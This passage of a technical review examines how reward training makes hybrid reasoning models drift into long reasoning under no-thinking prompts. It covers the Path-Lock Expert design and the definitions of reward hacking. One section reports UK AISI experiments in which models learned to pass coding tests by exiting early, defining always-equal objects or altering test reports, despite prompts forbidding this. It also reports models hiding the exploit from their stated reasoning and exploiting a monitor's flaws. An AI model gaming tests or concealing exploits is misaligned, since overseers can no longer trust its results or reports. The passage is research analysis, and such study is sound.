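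The tables for the individual factors give only length and accuracy, so the fall in reflection words can't be divided among the factors in the same way. The number of reflection words is also less stable than the length. In a second evaluation of the recipe, the length was almost the same (593 tokens), but there were 1,535 reflection words instead of 522.

Wang and colleagues recommend two more changes that their final recipe leaves out. One is to take the thinking and no-thinking answers from different questions. With 80,000 examples, this shortened Qwen2.5-7B's no-thinking answers from 1,086 tokens to 885, but accuracy fell from 63.2% to 56.1%. In Llama, it barely changed their length. Using each question only once also makes the dataset smaller, and the team preferred the larger one.

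The other change is a larger share of no-thinking examples. With the total held at 80,000, going from roughly equal shares to two no-thinking examples for each thinking one cut answer length to 761 tokens and raised accuracy to 66.8%. A four-to-one ratio didn't shorten the answers further. Wang and colleagues describe thinking mode as largely unaffected. That is roughly true of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, where thinking accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.1% between the mix with two thinking examples for each no-thinking one and the mix with the largest share of no-thinking examples. Over the same range, Llama's fell from 78.0% to 69.6%. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 31.3% to 20.6% and Llama's from 19.3% to 5.3%.

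Part of that loss must come from having fewer thinking examples, since the total was fixed. In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,500 thinking examples every time and varied only the number of no-thinking examples, from 375 to 6,000. Average thinking accuracy still fell, from 22.4% to 19.9%, so adding no-thinking examples does seem to reduce it slightly, even when the number of thinking examples stays the same.

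Cao and colleagues also compared training orders, and their results don't favour thinking first. Averaged over all the ratios, mixed training gave 69.5% accuracy in no-thinking mode with 287 tokens per answer, while thinking first gave 68.7% with 280. The two-phase advice may still hold, because Qwen3-4B already had both modes and their second phase contained no thinking examples. The results suggest that the order matters less for a model that can already switch modes.

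The recipe can reduce accuracy outside MATH500. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, it shortened the no-thinking answers from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 60.6%. The longer answers had apparently contained useful reasoning, which a developer who adopts the recipe should expect to lose along with the leakage.

### A separate path through the network

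Wang and colleagues suspected that better training examples would have only a limited effect while both modes used the same weights. Their *Path-Lock Expert* design duplicates the feed-forward part of every layer, which handles each token separately, so that thinking and no-thinking each have their own copy. The modes still share attention, the token embeddings and the output layer.

The prompt decides which copy runs:

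1. The software finds the last marker that opens the assistant's turn and searches only the text before it. Nothing in the answer now being written can change the path.
2. In that text, it looks for the last "think" or "no_think" flag. A later flag overrides an earlier one, and if there is no flag, the default is no-thinking.
3. It sets an index r to 1 for thinking or 0 for no-thinking.
4. Every layer uses feed-forward copy r, for every token of the prompt and the answer.
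5. The software stores r and keeps it until the answer ends.

None of this is learned. The software detected the right flag in each of 37,500 training examples. Only one copy runs, so each token takes as much computation as before, but the model needs about 1.67 times the storage.

The separation also affects training. Let α stand for the shared weights, β₀ for the no-thinking copy and β₁ for the thinking copy, and let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of examples in each mode. The loss is:

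L = π₀ L₀(α, β₀) + π₁ L₁(α, β₁)

The loss on thinking examples, L₁, doesn't contain β₀, so these examples can't change the no-thinking copy. But both losses contain the shared weights α, so thinking examples can still affect no-thinking answers.

The main experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the separate non-thinking model. The team used 27,000 examples of long reasoning and 27,000 direct answers. Qwen3-235B had written the direct answers in its no-thinking mode, and the team kept only those that were correct, short enough and free of reflection words. The baseline is the two-phase recipe on an ordinary network. These are the no-thinking results on AIME24:

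| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.3% | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| Two-phase recipe, shared weights | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Path-Lock Expert | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

In thinking mode the two trained models are about equal, at 60.0% and 61.3%. Path-Lock Expert's no-thinking mode is both cleaner and more accurate. The accuracy gain of 9.3 points, measured on ten answers to each of 30 problems, has a margin of error of about 8 points even if we treat the answers as independent. The differences in length and reflection words are much larger. Still, in no-thinking mode both trained models are far less accurate than the model they started from, which solved 63.3% of the problems by writing almost 10,000 tokens.

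The design helped less with the original Qwen3-4B, which has a built-in switch. Reflection words in its no-thinking answers fell from 2.54 to 0.39 and accuracy rose from 20.7% to 40.0%, but the average answer grew from 4,636 tokens to 5,597 (4,708 in another of the paper's tables).

### Architecture or data?

The no-thinking mode might avoid reflection simply because it imitates its training examples, since a stronger model wrote the direct answers and the team filtered out every reflection word. Wang and colleagues reply that the baseline learned from identical data, so any such benefit would help both models equally.

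The paper's tables don't fully support this. For Qwen2.5-7B, the baseline's scores are the same as those in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, whose models were trained on OpenR1-Math, not the new dataset. The Path-Lock model's MATH500 scores also appear under OpenR1-Math in the paper's comparison of datasets. The two models may well have shared a data source, but not the one described in the text. We can't check the Qwen3-4B baseline this way, but the choice of data matters there. With the architecture unchanged, no-thinking accuracy on AIME24 was 14.0% after training on OpenR1-Math and 44.7% after training on the new dataset. That gap is three times as large as the one between the architectures.

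As a further reply, the team retrained Path-Lock Expert on even more condensed direct answers. They argue that this should have helped if imitation explained the gains, but accuracy on AIME24 fell from 40.0% to 3.3%. We don't find this convincing. The team didn't train a shared-weight model on the condensed answers, so the test can't separate the effect of architecture from that of data. Answers can also be too condensed to teach anything useful. The two runs may also have started from different models. The caption names Qwen3-4B-Base for both, but 40.0% is the score listed elsewhere for the original Qwen3-4B.

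Two other comparisons are more helpful. With Llama-3.1-8B, both architectures were trained on 20,000 OpenR1-Math examples. In no-thinking mode, Path-Lock Expert scored 56.0% on MATH500, compared with 47.2% for shared weights, and 12.0% on AIME24, compared with 4.3%. These results suggest that the architecture improves accuracy, but they don't show whether it shortens responses or reduces reflection, because the tables don't report lengths or reflection words.

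In the other comparison, the team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on direct answers only and compared it with a Path-Lock model that had also learned long reasoning. On MATH500, the two models' no-thinking answers were almost the same length, at 358 and 368 tokens, with 0.02 reflection words each. On AIME24, they averaged 941 and 1,244 tokens. Very little of the long reasoning carried over into the no-thinking answers through the shared weights. A third model, trained on the same mixture of examples but with all its weights shared, would have shown how much the separate copies contributed.

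### Qwen's separate models

The most complete way to separate the modes is to train two models. Qwen did this in July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3 with a switch between thinking and non-thinking modes. In an announcement on X quoted by VentureBeat, the team said it had "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" and would train Instruct and Thinking models separately "so we can get the best quality possible". The team didn't mention leakage in the quoted statement.

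Qwen's documentation describes the new Qwen3-2507 models as a return to "Instruct-only and Thinking-only models". According to its model card, the largest Thinking model has only a thinking mode. Willison called the split a reversal of the April design in his blog post *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*.

Qwen later reversed course again, and by February 2026 Qwen3.5 had both modes in one model. According to Qwen's card for the two-billion-parameter version, it answers without thinking by default, and a setting in the software turns thinking on. Qwen no longer officially supports the flags that users could type into a message. Alibaba released the weights of a newer generation, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Because Qwen recombined the modes in Qwen3.5, its 2025 decision to separate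 them is weak evidence that a single model can't serve both purposes.

The separate models are also no guarantee of short answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is the model that averages nearly 10,000 tokens on AIME24, although its answers to other questions are much shorter:

| Benchmark | Separate Instruct model, tokens | Original Qwen3-4B without thinking, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 9,932 | 4,636 |
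| MATH500 | 1,813 | 1,004 |
| GPQA | 445 | 1,504 |
| MMLU-STEM | 296 | 612 |

On the two sets of science questions, the Instruct model behaves as a user would want a non-thinking model to behave. On competition mathematics, however, it writes about twice as much as the switchable model it replaced. Little of this text resembles thinking-mode output. Its AIME24 answers contain about 0.2 reflection words per thousand tokens, compared with about four for the original Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. The Instruct model seems to have learned to work through hard problems at length in a tidier style.

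We would expect that pattern if training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. VentureBeat reported that the largest Instruct model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on AIME 2025, which is also consistent with such training. Neither fact establishes how Qwen trained these models, but together they show that a model can still reason at length in its ordinary answer after the thinking mode is removed.

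### What a later reward would do

Neither Wang's nor Cao's team did reward training after fine-tuning on better examples. But Qwen3 comes close to a test of the two-phase order, and reward training under a no-thinking prompt still brought back its long reasoning.

Starting from a model that writes fewer reflection words under the no-thinking prompt might slow the return of long reasoning, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes. But a model trained with the recipe still wrote 522 reflection words on MATH500, or about one for every ten answers. At that rate, the 86,000 responses in Zhu and colleagues' 8B run would have contained about 9,000, which is plenty to reinforce, and competition problems would probably lead to more.

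*Separate weights.* Nobody has reported reward training on a Path-Lock model either. Suppose a developer trains one with GRPO, using only no-thinking prompts. The thinking copy never runs, so it doesn't change. The no-thinking copy and the shared weights still form a complete language model, as large as the original, and nothing in its structure limits the length of its answers. If longer answers are correct more often, their advantages will push those weights towards longer answers, just as they would in an ordinary network.

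In Qwen3, both modes use the same feed-forward weights, so a small update can revive thinking-mode behaviour the model already has. Path-Lock would block this route by giving each mode its own copy of those weights. Under a no-thinking prompt, a Path-Lock model can't use the thinking copy, so it would have to produce long reasoning with the no-thinking copy.

That may not be hard. Both copies start identical, and in the main experiment they came from a model that already wrote nearly 10,000 tokens on AIME24. Fine-tuning on 27,000 direct answers may have only suppressed this habit. The copies also share the same attention heads, and in Qwen3 a few of those heads account for much of the shift that reward training causes. We therefore expect reasoning to return, but more slowly than in Qwen3. It should return most slowly in a no-thinking copy made from a model that never learned long reasoning.

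Even when the two modes are completely separate models, rewarding the no-thinking model for correctness alone can bring long reasoning back. In a direct test, the PatternRL experiments found that this reward increased leaked reasoning in the non-thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, which had no thinking mode to switch back to.

Separation does protect each mode from the *other* mode's training. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, its no-thinking answers grew longer too. This can't happen with two separate models, or with Path-Lock Expert if the developer freezes the shared weights and trains only the thinking copy. If the shared weights stay trainable, training in thinking mode can still lengthen the no-thinking answers somewhat.

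The missing experiment on separate weights would compare an ordinary network with a Path-Lock model. Both would start from the same checkpoint, be fine-tuned on the same examples in the same order, and then be trained with GRPO on no-thinking prompts. A second Path-Lock run with the shared weights frozen would show whether long reasoning returns through attention or through the no-thinking copy. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer who rewards no-thinking answers for correctness should keep a length cap or a pattern penalty in the reward, even with separate weights or a separate model.

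## Judging whether the return of reasoning is a fault, and what a prompt can be relied on to control

Length caps and pattern penalties lower accuracy or take extra computing time, so a developer should add them only if long reasoning in no-thinking mode is a fault. Researchers disagree about whether it is. Some treat much the same behaviour as reward hacking, some as a side effect, and others as a goal of training.

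### A bonus for the wrong behaviour

Gan and colleagues call implicit thinking reward hacking, because it earns a bonus that was meant for short answers.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that fits this case. It compares two reward functions, usually a proxy that training uses and a true reward that expresses what the designer wants. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average reward that a policy π, meaning a way of behaving, earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

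J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

To apply the definition to AutoThink, someone has to write down the true reward. Suppose it depended on what the model does instead of on its first token. A direct solution would earn 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, and long reasoning would earn 1 or 0 wherever it appeared. With the MATH500 accuracies used earlier for the 1.5B model, the average rewards would be:

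| Behaviour | AutoThink's reward | Reward based on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solution, empty block | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Reasoning inside the block | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning after an empty block | 1.42 | 0.81 |

AutoThink's reward ranks reasoning after an empty block above a direct solution, while the behaviour-based reward ranks the direct solution higher. Both rewards are therefore hackable, and Gan's tests found that the trained model did reason after an empty block.

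However, the definition is easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomized policy is possible, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking by the outcome of training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

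By this test, whether the return of reasoning is a fault in AutoThink depends on how the model behaved before training. A model that always reasons inside the block scores 0.81 under the behaviour-based reward, and it scores the same if it moves that reasoning past the closing tag, so nothing has got worse. But under AutoThink's ellipsis prompt, the untrained model already gives some direct answers, and replacing those with long reasoning would lower the true reward. Gan's verdict seems right to that extent, because the bonus rewards brevity that the user doesn't get.

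### A cost that the reward leaves out

When the prompt fixes the mode, the model has no bonus to earn. Zhu and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and their model earned more reward by giving more of them. They describe the result as a change in mode control, in which behaviour from thinking mode becomes easier to express in no-thinking mode. The best argument for calling this a side effect is that training improved what the reward measured, and the reward did not penalise extra tokens.

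How much the extra tokens matter depends on the price of a token. On AIME, training Qwen3-8B added 26 points of accuracy for 4,500 more tokens per answer, or about 5.8 points per thousand tokens. Switching from the trained model to thinking mode added another 31 points for about 10,000 more tokens, or about 3.2 per thousand.

| What a thousand tokens per answer are worth to the developer | Best choice on AIME |
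|---|---|
| More than about 6 points of accuracy | Untrained model, no-thinking mode |
| About 3 to 6 points | Trained model, no-thinking mode |
| Less than about 3 points | Untrained model, thinking mode |

The thresholds would differ for other questions. If the true reward is accuracy minus the cost of tokens, this run lowers that reward for a developer in the top row and raises it for the others. Under Laidlaw's definition, the same run could therefore be reward hacking for one developer and not for another.

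### Training without thinking as a cheap first stage

Some developers want the reasoning to return. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses no-thinking training to improve a model's *thinking* mode. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate them all. Lowering the length limit reduces the computation but can severely harm the model. Training Qwen3-4B in thinking mode with a limit of about 4,000 tokens lowered its accuracy on AIME problems by more than 40%. Training with the same limit but an empty think block in every prompt raised thinking-mode accuracy by about 2% and made answers in that mode about 20% shorter.

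Their method, Thinking-Free Policy Initialization (TFPI), builds on this result:

1. Put an empty think block in every training prompt, and reward only correct final answers.
2. Train in three stages with rising length limits. For Qwen3-4B, these were about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. For the 1.5B and 7B DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, they were half as long.
3. Use the result in thinking mode, or continue with ordinary reinforcement learning in thinking mode.

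All the training problems were mathematical. The next table gives average accuracy in thinking mode over six benchmarks, which also cover science, programming and instruction following.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary training, equal compute | TFPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.0% | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.2% | 43.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3% | 60.2% | 63.8% |
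| Qwen3-14B | 66.8% | 66.9% | 67.8% |

The three stages together used less than 20% of the compute of a standard run with a 32,000-token limit. When the team followed them with ordinary training, Qwen3-4B reached 65.7%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary training alone with the same total compute. The 14B model gained much less, which Xu and colleagues attributed to training problems that were too easy for it.

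In the runs by Zhu's and Adhinarta's teams, there was little sign that no-thinking training could raise a model's performance above what it already achieved in thinking mode. With TFPI, however, Qwen3-4B's thinking-mode accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 73.6% to 79.9%, a gain that recovered thinking alone can't explain.

Long reasoning returned under the no-thinking prompt, and Xu and colleagues think this is part of why the method works. In the 1.5B model, the share of reasoning steps that verify earlier work fell sharply in the first stage, grew in the second and rose steeply in the third. The share in thinking mode followed the same pattern, so checking seems to have carried over from one mode to the other.

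Another method, from Zhang and colleagues' *When to Continue Thinking*, is designed to bring reasoning back on hard problems. It trains the model under a prompt that declares thinking finished, and subtracts a length penalty from the reward only when the accuracy of a group of responses reaches a threshold. At the strictest setting, the penalty applies only if every response in the group is correct. After training, the 7B model resumed reasoning on 81.5% of AIME problems and 0.3% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. It averaged 76.7% accuracy over five benchmarks with 5,142 tokens, compared with 77.0% and 6,853 tokens for ordinary GRPO.

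### Which verdict applies

Whether a long answer is a fault or a success depends on the project's aims, especially on whether anyone specified brevity. AutoThink did, by rewarding an empty thinking block, so a long answer that earns that reward defeats the reward's purpose. Zhang and colleagues asked for brevity only on problems that the model already solves reliably. A run that simply reuses the no-thinking template may have no specification, and the developer should decide on one before judging the result.

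It also matters who pays for the tokens. With TFPI, the developer pays for the training tokens and saves money overall. If a company deploys a model like Zhu's as a quick no-thinking option, its customers pay for the extra tokens and wait longer for answers. They are already using the cheaper mode, so they can't offset this by switching to it.

A claim about what the model learned can be wrong even if nobody minds the longer responses. Accuracy in no-thinking mode rose from 17% to 43% for Zhu's model, but this doesn't show that the model learned to solve these problems without thinking. In Liu and Honavar's audit, 42% to 79% of such gains depended on drift towards thinking mode. Xu and colleagues report length beside accuracy for their no-thinking results, so readers can see how response length changed as accuracy improved.

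### Why outcome training can undo a prompt

Whatever the verdict, the developer chose a mode through the prompt and training changed what that choice did. The reasons are not specific to thinking:

1. A prompt is an input. It affects the output only through the model's weights, and nothing else enforces it.
2. Training changes the weights, so the same prompt can produce different behaviour afterwards.
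3. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a response that follows the prompt and one that doesn't earn the same when both are correct. The reward then does nothing to preserve compliance for its own sake.
4. If responses that depart from the prompt are correct more often, training favours them.

The third step only removes a protection, and the fourth supplies the push. A simple model shows how strong it is. Suppose a model complies with the prompt in a share m of its responses, and is correct with probability s when it complies and q when it doesn't. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is

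ms + (1 − m)q

Increasing compliance changes this average in proportion to s − q, which is negative whenever departing from the prompt helps. In gradient training, the push on m is proportional to m(1 − m)(s − q), so it is weak while departures are rare and strengthens as they become common.

A bonus b for complying changes the last factor to s + b − q, so complying earns more reward only if b exceeds q − s. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, the difference between the two modes was 57 points, so a bonus would have to exceed 0.57 to outweigh a full return to thinking mode. Real training is more complicated because the model can follow the prompt partially and GRPO rescales the rewards, but comparing b with q − s is the right place to start.

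### Prompts that forbid an exploit

Experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a much more explicit instruction. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on programming problems in an environment with three known flaws. A program could pass the tests without solving the problem by exiting early with a success code, defining an object that counts as equal to anything, or altering the test report. The system prompt described these exploits and asked the model not to use them, but the reward depended on passing the tests and, to a small extent, on correct formatting.

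The team trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, each with KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to use the exploits at most of these settings, although the largest did so less consistently. The team also trained the 7B model with six versions of the prompt, which ranged from asking it not to hack to asking it to hack. It learned to hack under all six, soonest when asked to and latest when asked not to.

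The numbers fit the simple model above. A June 2026 follow-up by UK AISI describes problems so hard that the language model solved fewer than 2% of them honestly, while the exploits worked on all of them. The difference q − s was therefore close to its maximum of 1.

A prompt can still affect what training has a chance to reinforce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variants of reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for some. In the AISI experiments, even a prohibition may have helped models learn to hack by describing the exploits. Golechha and colleagues trained the two GPT-OSS models on synthetic documents about the exploits. Neither model learned to hack when the prompt left the exploits out, but both did when it described and forbade them.

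Even without further training, an instruction may have little effect on a model that already exploits its tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports a hacking rate of 80% under the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

The parallel with no-thinking mode is limited. The AISI prompt explicitly forbade a specific act, whereas an empty think block is a formatting cue that the model learned to follow with a short answer. A model that exploits the tests gets its reward without solving the problem, but Zhu's model did solve more problems, and no instruction forbade it from checking its work. Its return to long reasoning is therefore not evidence that a model will ignore a prohibition, and the exploit runs don't make long answers a form of misconduct. In both cases,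 though, the model could earn reward more easily by departing from the prompt.

### What can preserve compliance

A strong KL penalty keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues give a theoretical basis for doing this. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty for leaving the base policy sets a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The weaker the correlation between the two rewards, the stronger the penalty has to be.

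Weak penalties did little to prevent hacking. In three pairs of runs, UK AISI found that a 32B model learned to hack both without a penalty and with a coefficient of 0.02, where the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the loss. The penalty also made the models more likely to leave the exploit out of their stated reasoning. In a wider sweep up to 0.1, Golechha and colleagues found that hacking developed faster with lower coefficients. A strong penalty may work better against long reasoning than against hacking, because an exploit can be one unusual line of code, whereas the divergence of a long answer accumulates over thousands of tokens. But a strong penalty would also hold back other improvements.

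Mixing in supervised examples of short answers after an empty thinking block pushes a model to comply with a no-thinking prompt, no matter how often long answers are correct. But the examples have to show the behaviour the developer wants to keep. Liu and Honavar's fine-tuning on written-out reasoning moved Qwen3 further towards thinking mode than GRPO did. Qwen3 was trained on many short no-thinking examples before its release, but later reward training weakened their effect. Mixing in more of them during reward training might prevent this, but neither Zhu's team nor Liu and Honavar tried it.

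Adding a reward term for compliance addresses the third step of the argument directly. Compared with training for correctness alone, the PatternRL penalties of Wang and colleagues lowered the share of no-thinking answers with at least one fault by 13 points in the 4B model and 14 in the 8B model, while accuracy on the same test differed by less than one point. The result depends on how well the checker recognizes a fault. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of remedies for reward hacking, found that penalizing flagged responses worked better than removing them from the training data. But penalties from an inaccurate monitor did more damage to coding performance, and in some runs the model learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

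Software outside the model can stop the output after a set number of tokens, however training has changed the weights. This is the only one of these measures that guarantees anything, and it guarantees only a maximum length. The model can still use those tokens to reconsider its answer, and an answer cut off at the limit may contain no result. If the limit is applied only after training, a limit of 4,000 tokens would cut off many answers from a model like Zhu's, which averages 7,200 tokens on AIME.

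The developer should therefore train with a similar limit. The TFPI results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024 show how closely a model can adapt to the limit used in training. The tests all allowed up to about 32,000 tokens.

| Condition | Limit during training | Accuracy | Average tokens in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking | – | 29.6% | 16,700 |
| Untrained, no-thinking | – | 12.4% | 5,700 |
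| No-thinking, after stage 1 | 2,000 | 21.9% | 1,600 |
| No-thinking, after stage 2 | 4,000 | 31.5% | 3,400 |
| No-thinking, after stage 3 | 8,000 | 37.5% | 5,300 |

After the first stage, the model wrote short answers even though the test no longer required them. Its answers grew longer as the training limit rose. The prompt and the reward were the same in all three stages, so the limit had been keeping the answers short, and this effect lasted only until the model was trained further with a higher limit.

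### Small models and competition mathematics

All the direct evidence that long reasoning returns under a fixed text prompt comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, tested on about a hundred competition problems. This may be too little to support a general claim about prompts.

One clear counterexample is enough to show that a prompt gives no guarantee, and the Qwen3 and MiniCPM runs provide several. Showing that training on outcomes will *usually* weaken a prompt takes far more evidence. The exploit runs add evidence from programming and from a 120B model. Wang and colleagues also compared thinking and no-thinking modes in 25 model configurations, from families including Claude, GPT and Kimi, on 2,415 image tasks. Faulty answers, including those with leaked reasoning, were up to 49 points more common in no-thinking mode. Leakage is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to small models,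 but the team chose the tasks to provoke such faults, and a comparison of released models can't show that reward training caused them.

The effect may well be unusually large in mathematics. On competition problems, Liu and Honavar's untrained Qwen3-4B was 38 points more accurate with thinking than without. In the *Path-Lock Expert* tests by Wang and colleagues, thinking added only about 3 points for the Qwen3-4B model with shared weights on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Its no-thinking answers averaged 0.16 reflection words and fewer than 200 tokens. If the argument is right, reversion should be much weaker on such questions, because thinking improves accuracy so little and there is so little reflection to reinforce. Training the same model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions alone would test that prediction.
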